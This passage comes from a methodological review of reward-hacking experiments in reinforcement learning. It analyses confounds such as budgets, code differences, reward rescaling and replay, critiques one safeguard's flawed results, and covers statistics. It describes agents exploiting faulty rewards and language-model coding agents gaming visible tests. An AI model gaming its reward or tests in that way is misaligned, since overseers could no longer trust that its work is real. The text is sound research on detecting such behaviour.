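The budget also determines whether an agent can reach a planted flaw. Opryshko and colleagues added a false bonus to HalfCheetah that agents receive only above 6 metres per second. PPO's return of 1,744 over a 1,000-step episode corresponds to an average speed of 1.7 to 2.3 metres per second, depending on the control cost. At that speed, it would rarely or never qualify for the bonus. SAC's return corresponds to more than 10 metres per second. After 10 million training steps, PPO's return of 6,241 corresponds to 6.2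 to 6.8 metres per second, just fast enough to qualify. So PPO might appear to resist the flaw at 1 million steps and then start exploiting it later, with no change in how it treats rewards. To rule this out, experimenters can start both algorithms from the same competent policy, or keep training the slower one until it can reach the flaw.

### Differences in code and settings

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2018) examined how random seeds, codebases, reward scale and other factors affect results. The researchers trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves were clearly different.

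Engstrom and colleagues (2020) then asked why PPO outperforms TRPO. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they found that PPO performed just as well without its clipping, and that TRPO matched PPO when given the same code-level additions. This seems to contradict the original PPO paper, in which the version without clipping or a penalty did worse than a random policy on HalfCheetah. The code-level additions may explain the difference, since clipping would matter less if normalised inputs, rescaled rewards and a gradually falling learning rate already keep updates stable.

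Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) studied the question on a much larger scale. They wrote a single on-policy algorithm with many interchangeable parts and trained 250,000 agents with different combinations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists observation normalisation, which puts all the agent's inputs on a similar scale, among the choices that mattered most. A contributor to CleanRL, the codebase that Khraishi and Okhrati used, also considers it mandatory for a high score in MuJoCo. Like normalisation, the handling of time limits is unrelated to the quality of the reward, but the survey reports that treating a time limit as a true ending lowers performance by 20 to 40% on standard MuJoCo tasks.

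Tianshou lists published HalfCheetah results beside its own, all for 1 million steps:

| Results from | SAC | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianshou | 12,139 | 5,784 | 4,471 |
| Spinning Up (OpenAI) | about 11,520 | about 1,670 | about 850 |
| Baselines (OpenAI) | – | about 1,700 | about 1,350 |
| The paper that introduced TD3 | 2,347 | 1,795 | −16 |

In every row, SAC has the highest return, followed by PPO and then TRPO. This order can reverse across rows. Tianshou's PPO had more than twice the return of the SAC in the TD3 paper, and Tianshou's TRPO had nearly twice. Tianshou warns that settings, numbers of seeds and even the measure of return differ between sources, so the table doesn't show whose code is best.

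Even a single source may not compare the algorithms on equal terms. In OpenAI's *Benchmarks for Spinning Up Implementations*, on-policy algorithms are scored on their average performance during training, when the agent still acts with some randomness, while off-policy algorithms are scored in separate tests without that randomness. OpenAI also states that its TRPO and PPO are weaker because they lack some standard tricks. *Effective Reinforcement Learning Control using Conservative Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) gives SAC and TD3 networks with two layers of 256 units but gives PPO two layers of 64, which have one sixteenth as many connections between them.

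A change unrelated to reinforcement learning, such as a different optimiser, can affect returns as much as the choice of algorithm. The optimiser is the routine that turns each error signal into a change in the network's weights. Kegreisz (2025), in *ANO*, trained SAC for 1 million steps with ten seeds and changed only the optimiser. With default optimiser settings, HalfCheetah returns ranged from 6,457 to 10,852, and Hopper returns from 703 to 2,926. The lowest Hopper return is less than an agent would get by standing still. The highest returns in both tasks came from an optimiser that Kegreisz designed. The best of the four optimisers designed by others was the widely used Adam, with returns of 9,478 in HalfCheetah and 2,922 in Hopper.

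More recent work shows that the problem persists in mature codebases. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran five well-known versions of PPO with matching settings on 56 Atari games. Three of them beat a professional human tester in half of their runs, while the other two did so in fewer than 15%. One of those two was Tianshou, whose PPO did best in the HalfCheetah table, so a codebase can be strong on one set of tasks and weak on another. Scores for the three stronger versions still differed significantly in nine games, though in three of these the difference disappeared once all versions used the same maximum episode length.

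Hundal and colleagues also repeated an earlier HalfCheetah study with a different codebase. It used DDPG, the algorithm from which TD3 was developed, and five seeds per setting. Two of the three conclusions they checked changed. One was that unscaled rewards worked best, but the replication found no clear difference among the three reward scales. The third conclusion, about batch size, did not change. Hundal and colleagues identified 23 papers that treat different versions of an algorithm as interchangeable.

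The obvious control for a safeguard is to run the same code with and without it and change nothing else. If the experimenters also want to compare it with a different algorithm, they should train each algorithm on both the true reward and the faulty one. Suppose plain PPO earns a true return of 2,000 when trained on the true reward and 1,800 when trained on the faulty one, while SAC with the safeguard earns 10,000 and 7,000. SAC's true return is higher in both cases, but it falls by 30% under the faulty reward, while PPO's falls by only 10%. PPO's smaller drop may only mean that it learned too slowly to find the flaw.

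### Does a large false bonus reach every algorithm in full?

PPO code for MuJoCo commonly rescales the reward before the agent learns from it. A contributor to CleanRL calls this step bizarre but reports that it works. In a common version, the code keeps a running discounted sum of past rewards, $G_t = \gamma G_{t-1} + r_t$, and tracks its standard deviation $\sigma_G$. It then divides each reward by $\sigma_G$ and limits the result to a fixed range, often −10 to 10:

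$$\hat r_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r_t}{\sigma_G},\ -10,\ 10\right)$$

Reward clipping is separate from the probability-ratio clipping that defines PPO. Standard SAC code usually leaves the reward unchanged.

In the altered Ant task, for example, the minimum bonus is 4,000 points. Suppose the ant earns about 4 points on an ordinary step. Over a full episode, $G$ climbs from 0 towards 400, so $\sigma_G$ is about 80. Dividing by $\sigma_G$ reduces an ordinary reward to 0.05 and the bonus to 50, which the code then clips to 10. The bonus therefore equals the reward from 200 ordinary steps for PPO and 1,000 for SAC.

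The cut lasts only as long as the bonus is rare. If the ant collects a bonus $B$ on a random share $p$ of its steps, the bonus itself soon dominates $\sigma_G$:

$$\sigma_G \approx B\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-\gamma^2}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{B}{\sigma_G} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma^2}{p}}$$

The size of the bonus cancels out. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the rescaled bonus exceeds 10 only if $p$ is below about 1 in 5,000. These are the values once $\sigma_G$ has caught up:

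| Share of steps with the bonus | $\sigma_G$ | Ordinary reward | Bonus | Bonus in ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First encounter | 80 | 0.05 | 10 (cut from 50) | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 0.0044 | 4.4 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,800 | 0.0014 | 1.4 | 1,000 |

PPO's reward clipping can therefore delay the discovery of a huge bonus, but the bonus remains attractive once the agent collects it regularly. In HalfCheetah, clipping wouldn't even delay discovery. At the speed required for the bonus, $\sigma_G$ is about 120, so a 230-point bonus is scaled to 1.9, which is within the clipping range. These are calculations rather than experimental results, since Opryshko and colleagues trained only TD3 on these tasks.

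Rescaling can also interfere with a safeguard. In Ant, the screening method checks a reward if it differs from the prediction by at least 2 points. If the same threshold were applied after rescaling with $\sigma_G$ at 80, the reward would have to differ by at least 160 points on the original scale to be checked.

The right control is to train SAC and PPO with and without the same reward rescaling and clipping. If SAC avoids the hack as often as PPO when both use clipped rewards, and PPO finds it as often as SAC when both use raw rewards, the preprocessing is preventing the hack. Experimenters should also record each reward before and after preprocessing, because "proxy return" could otherwise refer to either value.

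### How long a corrupted reward stays in training

*Conservative Soft Actor-Critic* uses a replay buffer of 1 million transitions for SAC and TD3, so a run of 1 million steps never discards any. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* that a buffer may keep data for the entire training period. PPO makes several passes over each batch, often ten, and then discards it.

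The difference in exposure is large. Suppose SAC draws 256 random transitions from its buffer after every step. A transition that enters at step $t$ of a run of $T$ steps will then come up about

$$\sum_{n=t}^{T}\frac{256}{n} \approx 256\,\ln\frac{T}{t}$$

times. If the agent touches a hidden button once, at step 100,000 of 1 million, it learns from that bonus about 590 times. PPO would learn from it ten times. Sestini and colleagues define the replay ratio as the number of updates per step in the environment, and cite recent algorithms with ratios of 8 and 16. At a ratio of 8, the same transition would come up about 4,700 times.

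What this does to reward hacking depends on how often the flaw appears:

- A rare bonus is easier for SAC to learn, because a single lucky encounter keeps influencing the critic. PPO has to encounter it repeatedly.
- A flaw that appears on most steps gives PPO fresh corrupted rewards in every batch, so discarding the old ones offers no protection.
- A temporary flaw lingers in SAC's buffer. If a sensor gives false rewards for the first 200,000 steps and is then repaired, two thirds of the buffer still comes from the faulty period at step 300,000, and a fifth at the end of a 1-million-step run. PPO's next batch after the repair contains none.

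PPO's networks retain what they learned from discarded data, so PPO can also keep pursuing a bonus for a while after the repair.

Experimenters can isolate the effect of replay by removing each corrupted transition from SAC's buffer after ten uses, which roughly matches PPO's exposure. A plain SAC agent treated this way is a useful baseline for any safeguard that filters the buffer. Shrinking the buffer is less informative because it also reduces the variety of ordinary experience. Changing the replay ratio has a similar drawback because it also affects ordinary learning. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raising the ratio from 1 to 2 improved the proposed method's Hopper return from 3,579 to 4,053 without corrupted rewards.

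### SAC's balance between reward and entropy

SAC weighs reward against entropy, so the size of the rewards affects how randomly the agent acts. For a fixed set of actions, SAC trains the policy to give each action a probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is the predicted value and $\alpha$ is the entropy coefficient. If there are two actions whose values differ by 1 point and $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent chooses the better one 88% of the time. Halving both values reduces this to 73%.

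This matters for safeguards that scale rewards or values down, as Singha's does. An agent with such a safeguard may act more randomly and explore more, which can raise or lower its true return whether or not the method has detected a flaw. Corruption that makes rewards larger may have the opposite effect on exploration.

Automatic adjustment of $\alpha$ corrects for a uniform change in reward scale, but not for a bonus that exists in only a few states, because $\alpha$ is usually a single number for the whole task. Suppose a huge bonus makes the policy almost deterministic in some states, and the algorithm responds by raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 50. In other states, the agent would then choose the better of the two actions only 50.5% of the time. Its true return could fall because it moves almost at random in ordinary states, even if it seldom collects the bonus.

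The published evidence on reward scale is mixed. The method in *Hyperspherical Normalization* rescales rewards by default. Without that step, its return fell from 4,053 to 2,932 in Hopper and from 6,938 to 5,786 in Walker2d, but rose from 12,022 to 12,775 in HalfCheetah. The results without rescaling come from only three seeds, and their Hopper interval is wide, from 2,007 to 3,858. These results and the DDPG replication by Hundal and colleagues suggest that the best scale depends on both the task and the code.

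A simple control is to train plain SAC with every reward multiplied by the average factor that the safeguard applies. If this reproduces most of the improvement, the safeguard mainly changed the balance between reward and entropy. Experimenters can also multiply $\alpha$ by the same factor as the rewards to keep that balance unchanged, and they can report the policy's entropy during training.

### Why a trust region does not stop the drift

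TRPO and PPO limit how far each update can move the policy from a reference policy. These limits are not evidence of caution about the reward, because the reference policy changes with every update. In the PPO formula in the documentation of DI-engine, another reinforcement learning library, the denominator of the probability ratio is the policy from update $k$. At the next update, the denominator is policy $k+1$.

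A simplified robot shows how far the policy can move. Suppose its policy draws torques from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, and each update can only shift the mean. For a shift of $\Delta$, the KL divergence is $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$. A limit of $\delta = 0.01$ therefore allows

$$\Delta = \sigma\sqrt{2\delta} \approx 0.14\,\sigma$$

per update. If $k$ updates all push in the same direction, the total shift is $k\Delta$ and the divergence from the starting policy is $k^2\delta$. After 100 updates, the mean has moved by 14 standard deviations and the divergence is 100, although no single update exceeded 0.01. With 2,000 steps per batch, a run of 1 million steps has 500 updates.

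How far the policy moves from its starting point depends on whether the updates share a direction. If random errors push each update in an independent direction, the expected divergence from the start is only $k\delta$, or 5 after 500 updates. If a consistent flaw pushes them all the same way, it is 2,500. These figures only illustrate the contrast, because real torques have limits and real updates are never this regular. They suggest that a trust region gives some protection against reward noise and much less against systematic error, which is the kind that causes hacking. An experiment in which TRPO performs well under Gaussian noise is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a false bonus.

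A trust region can still delay a hack. PPO's clipping removes the incentive to raise an action's probability much beyond 1.2 times its old value in one batch, however large the bonus. But 25 such increases in a row multiply the probability by about 95, enough to raise it from 1% to about 95%.

Experimenters can test whether TRPO prevents a hack or only delays it by training with several values of $\delta$, its limit on each policy update, and running longer when $\delta$ is smaller. If the hack appears in every run once the policy has moved a similar distance from its starting point, the limit only delayed the hack. A second test keeps this limit and adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy that does not exploit the flaw. If only the version with the penalty avoids the hack, the protection comes from the reference policy, which plain TRPO does not have.

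## How can a policy that avoids the hack be told from one that failed to learn?

Most flaws in a reward take some skill to exploit. Anything that makes an agent learn worse, such as a bug, a poor learning rate or a short training run, can therefore reduce hacking as much as a real safeguard does. Researchers who count only exploits can't tell whether a safeguard worked or the agent learned poorly.

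### Do more capable agents hack more?

Pan and colleagues were the first to study this question systematically. They trained agents on nine faulty proxy rewards and varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the width and depth of their neural networks. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Does the true return fall as the network grows? | Is the fall sudden? |
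|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too lightly | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average velocity instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures velocity only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic policy | Penalises health costs too lightly | No | – |
| Pandemic policy | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
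| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | – |
| Blood glucose | Counts health risk instead of money spent | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues call the sudden falls phase transitions. In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that should join a highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway kept their speed. This raised the average velocity but made the average commute longer, because the stopped car never left the ramp.

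They also tested three measures of capability other than network size. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that underweights smooth movement first raised the true return and then lowered it, although the table lists no harm from larger networks for what appears to be the same flaw. Finer control over acceleration in the traffic task and more infection testing in the pandemic task also lowered the true return. The proxy return stayed roughly constant in both, so these two results don't strictly fit the update definition of reward hacking.

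The study can't rank algorithms, because it used only one in each environment (PPO for traffic and the pandemic, SAC for glucose, and IMPALA, a distributed actor-critic method, for Riverraid). But it does show that a low exploit count is weak evidence that a safeguard works, since in five of the nine cases an experimenter could have improved the true return just by using a smaller network.

Pan and colleagues used this fact when they built a test for hacking detectors. They chose small or medium-sized networks as trusted policies, and the detectors measured how far another policy's actions were from a trusted policy's. The detectors scored between 45% and 89%, where guessing gives 50%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. Distance alone also can't distinguish a hack from an improvement or from incompetence, since all three make a policy act differently from the trusted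 one.

Later tests on language models gave conflicting results on whether more capable models hack more. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that hacking in one coding environment appeared abruptly above a certain model size. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in coding agents working on long tasks. Almost all its models passed the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on hidden tests.

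The difference probably depends on whether the exploit or the task is harder. If weak agents can already satisfy the proxy, greater capability mostly helps with the real task. But in Ant and HalfCheetah, an agent has to run well before it can reach the planted flaws, so a weak learner will look safe.

### Discounting rewards that seem uncertain

Singha's method, Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting, shows how hard this confound is to exclude. The agent chooses the action with the highest score

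$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{1 + \lambda\,\big(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\big)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average value predicted by five estimators, $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of their predictions, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the rewards given by three simulated human annotators. With the published settings, $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, the denominator is simply $1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h$.

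This rule can hold back learning even when the reward is correct. Suppose the estimators' value is 100 for a good hop, with a disagreement of 5, and 30 for a shuffle, with a disagreement of 0.5. If we ignore the annotators, the hop scores 17 and the shuffle 20, so the agent shuffles. Larger values usually come with larger absolute disagreement, and a skilled hopper's discounted return is around 300.

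When values are negative, the rule favors uncertain actions instead of penalizing them. An action worth −10 scores −10 if the uncertainty is 0 and −5 if it is 1. Singha's proof that the score is non-negative and falls as uncertainty rises covers only positive values.

Singha also gives a convergence proof, but for a different rule. In the proof, the discount multiplies only the immediate reward and stays fixed as the value estimates change. In the formula above, the discount divides the entire predicted value, and $\sigma_m$ changes whenever the estimators do.

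The annotators are a bigger problem for the experiments. Each reports the true reward plus random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for one annotator and 0.3 for another, while for the third it is 0.2 in ordinary states but 1.0 in trap states, which have a false reward. As a result, $\sigma_h$ is typically about 0.2 in ordinary states and 0.6 in trap states. The experimenter has in effect labelled the traps for the agent, and none of the baselines receives these labels. Singha's main text describes one annotator as consistently tempted by the traps, but the appendix formulas contain no such bias.

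### Gridworld agents that avoid the traps and miss the goal

The comparison with TRPO, CPO and CQL used a 10-by-10 gridworld. CQL, conservative Q-learning, lowers the predicted value of actions that are rare in its data. The goal gives 10 points and ends the episode, and each of three traps appears to give 4 points per visit. Every step subtracts 0.1 points, and an episode lasts at most 80 steps. The table covers the last 100 training episodes and also includes DQN, a standard value-based algorithm.

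| Method | Average proxy return | Trap visits in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 165.9 | 4,290 |
| CPO | 166.4 | 4,301 |
| TRPO | 168.7 | 4,359 |
| CQL | 169.0 | 4,367 |
| Singha's method | 1.2 | 274 |

Singha reports this as a 93.6% reduction in reward hacking and says the low return is intentional, because the agent avoids the traps. On these figures, though, the agent behaved much like one that had learned nothing. An agent that walked straight to the goal would need 18 steps and earn about 8.2 points without entering a trap. Singha's agent visited traps 2.7 times per episode, which earned it about 11 points, and it lost at most 8 to step costs. Its average return was only 1.2, so it can hardly ever have reached the goal, which is worth 10 points. An agent that spread its 80 steps evenly over the grid would enter the traps 2.4 times per episode, almost as often.

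The other four methods rank in the same order by return as by trap visits, which suggests that they differ slightly in how well they optimise the faulty reward. CPO's result is also little evidence about constrained learning, because the agent evidently received no cost for traps. It made 43 trap visits per episode, which would have exceeded its cost limit of 0.5 many times over if the cost had counted them.

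In a smaller grid of 6 by 6 cells with one trap, Singha reports both returns:

| Agent | Proxy return | True return | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 57.8 | −19.8 | 77.6 |
| Singha's method | 9.1 | −4.0 | 3.2 |

Singha defines the gap as the absolute difference between the two returns. For the new method, this is 13.1, not the reported 3.2. Averaging over runs can't explain the discrepancy, because the average gap can't be smaller than the gap between the average returns. The corrected figures give a reduction of 83% instead of the reported 95.9%.

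The two returns also can't come from the same episodes if the true and proxy rewards differ only at the trap. A true return of −4.0 is the total for 40 steps at −0.1 each, and 40 steps is the longest possible episode, so this agent never reached the goal. A proxy return of 9.1 is what an agent would get by walking directly to the opposite corner.

Other gridworld results have the same weakness, because they count how often the agent entered the trap but don't show whether it reached the goal. Ordinary Q-learning entered the trap 16 times. The new method entered it 4 times when its formula used only the estimators' disagreement, 9 times when it used only the annotators', and about 0 times when it used both. When Singha added up to 30% noise to the annotations, the new method still averaged 0.4 safety violations, while the baseline rose from 6.2 to 23.4. But noisier annotations also make the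 method discount every reward more heavily, and an agent that ignores its reward would pass this test too. Singha notes that values of $\lambda$ above 10 reduce exploration and lower the final return.

### A hopper that earns 42 points

Singha also compared the method with PPO and SAC on Hopper-v4 and Walker2d-v4, with 1 million training steps and ten runs. These tasks contain no planted flaw, but agents might exploit the physics, for example by vibrating their joints or leaning. The tasks also have no trap states, so the annotators' disagreement is about the same everywhere and gives the agent no guidance.

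Singha sets a reference line for "aligned" return at 42 in Hopper and 110 in Walker2d. PPO and SAC drifted away from the line in Hopper and reached about 350 in Walker2d, which Singha interprets as exploitation. The new method stayed near 110 in Walker2d.

Standing still for a full episode earns about 1,000 points in either Hopper or Walker2d. Under the stock reward, a hopper that never moves backwards and has a return of 42 must have fallen within about 42 steps, or a third of a second. A walker with a return of 110 would have fallen in under a second. Even a return of 350 is far below the thousands of points that PPO and SAC usually reach in Walker2d, so the policies said to exploit the reward had barely learned to stay up.

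The justification for the thresholds is a reference policy trained separately, with 20 seeds, on a reward that penalises joint acceleration with a coefficient of 0.1. It averaged 41.1 in Hopper and 108.3 in Walker2d. Singha doesn't state whether these returns include the penalty, and neither answer rescues the thresholds:

- If the returns leave the penalty out, the reference policy fell almost immediately and can't represent stable walking.
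- If they include it, a robot could have walked well and lost most of its points to the penalty. But the thresholds then apply only to returns with the same penalty subtracted, and a robot that stood nearly motionless would still have earned far more than the reference policy.

Singha also attributes the Walker2d threshold to a 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning, which is older than the Walker2d-v4 task. According to the appendix, Singha inspected policies above the thresholds by hand to verify that they moved forward stably. This is hard to reconcile with treating a return above the threshold as a sign of exploitation.

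The simplest explanation of the MuJoCo results is that all three methods trained poorly and Singha's method learned least. Episode lengths and distances travelled would show whether this is right. Even if it is wrong, the experiment can't show reward hacking by PPO or SAC, because it has no separate true return.

### Why a small gap can mean nothing happened

In the 6 by 6 grid, an agent that paced back and forth away from the trap would have proxy and true returns that were both −4.0. The gap between them would be 0, which is better than the gap for any agent in the table.

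*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines a signed version of the gap,

$$g(\pi) = J_R(\pi) - J_{R^*}(\pi)$$

and warns that it depends on the units and offset of the proxy. Its value also depends on what the agent achieves, as an invented example based on the altered HalfCheetah shows. Suppose one cheetah collects the smallest possible bonus, 230 points, on 20 steps.

| Cheetah | Proxy return | True return | Gap |
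|---|---|---|---|
| Motors off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs without the bonus | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Runs and collects the bonus on 20 steps | 14,100 | 9,500 | 4,600 |

If the cheetahs are ranked only by the gap, the one that doesn't move ties with the best one, and the one that loses only 5% of its true return comes last.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* suggests also reporting $g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the policy before training, to distinguish a flaw present from the start from one that training made worse. This works for a constant error in HalfCheetah but can mislead in Hopper. If the proxy adds 1 point to every step, an untrained hopper that falls after 20 steps has a gap of 20, and a perfect hopper that stays up for 1,000 steps has a gap of 1,000. The difference of 980 reflects only that the hopper learned to stay up. Neither version of the gap can replace reporting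 both returns.

Singha also uses "alignment gap" to mean the difference between the reward signal of EDAC, an algorithm that uses disagreement between critics to avoid overestimates, and the discounted signal of Singha's own method. That method divides positive values by a number greater than 1, so its design almost guarantees a lower signal, and the difference is not evidence about the true reward.

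### Training on a reward known to be wrong

A safeguard can also look good because its data or starting policy already contains the right behaviour. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provides an example from offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and never acts in the environment during training. Li, Misra and colleagues took recorded hopper data and replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1.

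The policies trained on these wrong rewards often did significantly better than both the policy that produced the data and a policy trained to copy it. They stayed upright longer, and in some cases beat policies trained on the true reward. The same effect appeared with five offline algorithms, including CQL, and dozens of datasets.

Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions that lead outside the recorded data. This gives the agent an incentive to stay in familiar situations for as long as possible, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. The recordings are also biased because an episode stops when the robot falls, so long recordings come from robots that hopped well. An agent that stays inside the data therefore learns to hop, and the reward has little effect.

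An experimenter who had tested a safeguard on this data with a faulty reward might have wrongly credited the safeguard with the good result. Li and colleagues recommend training offline algorithms on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to measure how much of the performance comes from the data. They also warn that the bias can lead to the wrong behaviour even when the reward is correct.

They state that online algorithms, which gather their own data, don't have this robustness. But training with a reward of zero is still a useful control for online safeguards that start with clean transitions or a trusted policy. If a safeguard reaches a true return of 3,000 when trained on the faulty proxy and 2,900 when trained on a reward of zero, nearly all of its performance came from those transitions or that policy, and the experiment shows little about how it handles a faulty reward.

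The choice of wrong reward matters more in online training than in offline training. In Hopper, random rewards between 0 and 1 act as a bonus for staying upright, and negated rewards encourage falling, so a reward of zero is the least confounding choice for tasks where a fall ends the episode.

### Who decides that an episode was a hack?

Shihab and colleagues labelled whole episodes instead of comparing returns. Their data contain 15,247 episodes from 15 environments, four of them MuJoCo tasks with energy efficiency as the true objective. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each of the other 13,091 episodes counted as a hack if at least three of six automatic detectors flagged it. The experts found hacking in 16.2% of the MuJoCo episodes they labelled, and the figure over the full data was 18.4%.

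Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that labelling episodes with their own detectors is circular, and they calculate the detectors' accuracy only from expert labels. By those labels, 78% of the flagged episodes were hacks. The detectors could also mistake a good policy for a hack, because only two of the six compare the proxy with the true objective. Three of the others look for extreme scores and unusual patterns of actions or reward. A cheetah that ran much better than the rest could trigger all three and be labelled a hacker, even if its true return was excellent. A cheetah that never learned to run would produce ordinary-looking episodes.

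Comparisons between algorithms have the same weakness. In the expert-labelled episodes, SAC had the lowest hacking rate (17.8%) and A3C, an older on-policy method, had the highest (26.4%). Shihab and colleagues attribute SAC's result to conservative policy updates, although standard SAC doesn't limit how far an update can move the policy. The mix of tasks could also explain SAC's low rate. Hacking was more common in Atari games (28.7%) than in MuJoCo, and two of the five algorithms, standard DQN and Rainbow, can't run MuJoCo tasks because they need a finite list of actions. If SAC's episodes came mostly from MuJoCo, that alone would lower its rate.

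In the reported experiments, hacking typically began between episodes 200 and 800, once agents had become capable enough to find exploits. An algorithm that learned slowly could therefore have a low hacking rate simply because it was not yet capable of finding exploits in many of its episodes.

### A protocol that separates the two explanations

The tests by Opryshko and colleagues come closest to a sound design for MuJoCo. They report both returns and give all methods the same settings, and their oracle agent and frozen policy make it possible to express how much a method learned as a share of what it could have learned:

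$$\text{progress} = \frac{J_{R^*}(\pi) - J_{R^*}(\pi_{\text{frozen}})}{J_{R^*}(\pi_{\text{oracle}}) - J_{R^*}(\pi_{\text{frozen}})}$$

If the frozen policy has a true return of 500 and the oracle 10,000, a safeguarded agent at 9,050 has made 90% of the possible progress. An agent at 1,450 has made 10%, and its clean record on exploits means little. The proxy return then helps to explain a low or high score:

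| Proxy return | True return | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the oracle's | Close to the oracle's | The agent learned the task and left the flaw alone |
| Close to the frozen policy's | Close to the frozen policy's | The agent learned little |
| Far above the oracle's | Well below the oracle's | The agent exploits the flaw at the expense of the task |
| Far above the oracle's | Close to the oracle's | The agent collects the false reward but still does the task |

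For this comparison, the experimenters have to measure the oracle's proxy return too, by running the trained oracle and adding up the faulty reward.

Experimenters also have to show that the agent could have reached the hack. The easiest way is to show that the same algorithm finds it without the safeguard, as TD3 did in the altered MuJoCo tasks. If the unprotected agent doesn't find the flaw, they can train a policy on the false bonus alone and check that its proxy return beats the oracle's. This shows that the hack exists and raises the proxy return, but not that ordinary training would find it. The safeguarded agent must also have come close enough to the flaw for the test to count. If the bonus requires a speed of 6 metres per second and the cheetah never exceeds 4, the run doesn't test the safeguard, so a report should include the share of steps on which the agent met the speed condition.

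A test without a harmful flaw shows whether the safeguard is too cautious. Opryshko and colleagues built one in Box Moving, a gridworld where the agent should push a box upwards. In the main version, a button gives 5 false points but leads the agent to push the box down. In the harmless version, the agent can collect the 5 points and still push the box up. Their screening method accepted every transition in the harmless version and matched the oracle. A method that suppresses all surprising rewards would fail this test.

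Tuning a method's settings by true return uses information that a designer wouldn't have, but tuning them by proxy return favours the settings that hack best. One solution is to tune the learning rate, network size and similar settings on the unmodified task, where the two rewards are the same, giving each method the same number of trials. The strength of the safeguard can't be set this way, because the best strength is often zero when the reward is correct. Experimenters can instead tune it on a different planted flaw and then keep it fixed for the test.

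### How many seeds are enough?

A safeguard that fails occasionally takes more runs to expose than one that always fails. If a method hacks in a quarter of its runs, there is a 42% chance that none of three seeds will show it, and a 6% chance that none of ten will. Recent work sometimes relies on few runs, as in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, whose main results are averages over three seeds.

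Consider two invented methods with eight runs each. Method A usually does very well but collapses twice, and method B is mediocre and steady.

| Method | True returns | Mean | 95% interval | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,900; 2,300; 9,600; 9,800; 10,000; 10,200; 10,400; 10,600 | 8,100 | 5,000 to 11,200 | 9,900 |
| B | 7,000; 7,400; 7,600; 7,900; 8,100; 8,300; 8,600; 9,100 | 8,000 | 7,400 to 8,600 | 7,975 |

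The standard error of a mean is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $n$ is the number of runs, as given in textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For method A, it is $3{,}718/\sqrt{8}$, or about 1,315. Multiplying this by 2.36, the value from Student's t-distribution for eight runs, gives a 95% margin of about 3,100 on either side of the mean.

The upper end of A's interval is higher than the score of any of its runs because the t-distribution assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, and A's scores form two clusters. A bootstrap avoids that assumption by drawing eight scores at random from the original eight, with repeats allowed, taking their mean, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these means runs from about 5,200 to 10,200. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap by default, but the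 t-distribution when the scores fit its assumptions, because the bootstrap generally needs more data to give a narrow interval.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends computing confidence intervals for results across several tasks with a stratified bootstrap, which redraws the runs separately within each task. It cautions that these intervals are too narrow with only three runs. It also favours the interquartile mean, which *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes as the average of the middle 50% of runs. This mean is useful for comparing ordinary performance because it resists outliers.

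In a safety test, the outliers may matter most. The interquartile mean puts A almost 2,000 points ahead of B because it drops both of A's collapsed runs. The ordinary means are nearly equal, and an interval for their difference runs from about −3,000 to 3,200, so the experiment shows that A sometimes collapses but not which method is better on average. Whether A hacked or failed to learn in those two runs depends on their proxy returns. A proxy return of 14,000 with a true return of 1,900 would indicate a hack, while 1,900 for both would indicate failed learning. Plotting both returns for every run would show which happened.

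Large comparisons produce some differences by chance. If five safeguards are each tested against a baseline on four tasks, on average one of the 20 comparisons will look significant at the 5% level even if no safeguard has any effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for this, for example with the Bonferroni method, which here would lower the threshold to 0.25%.

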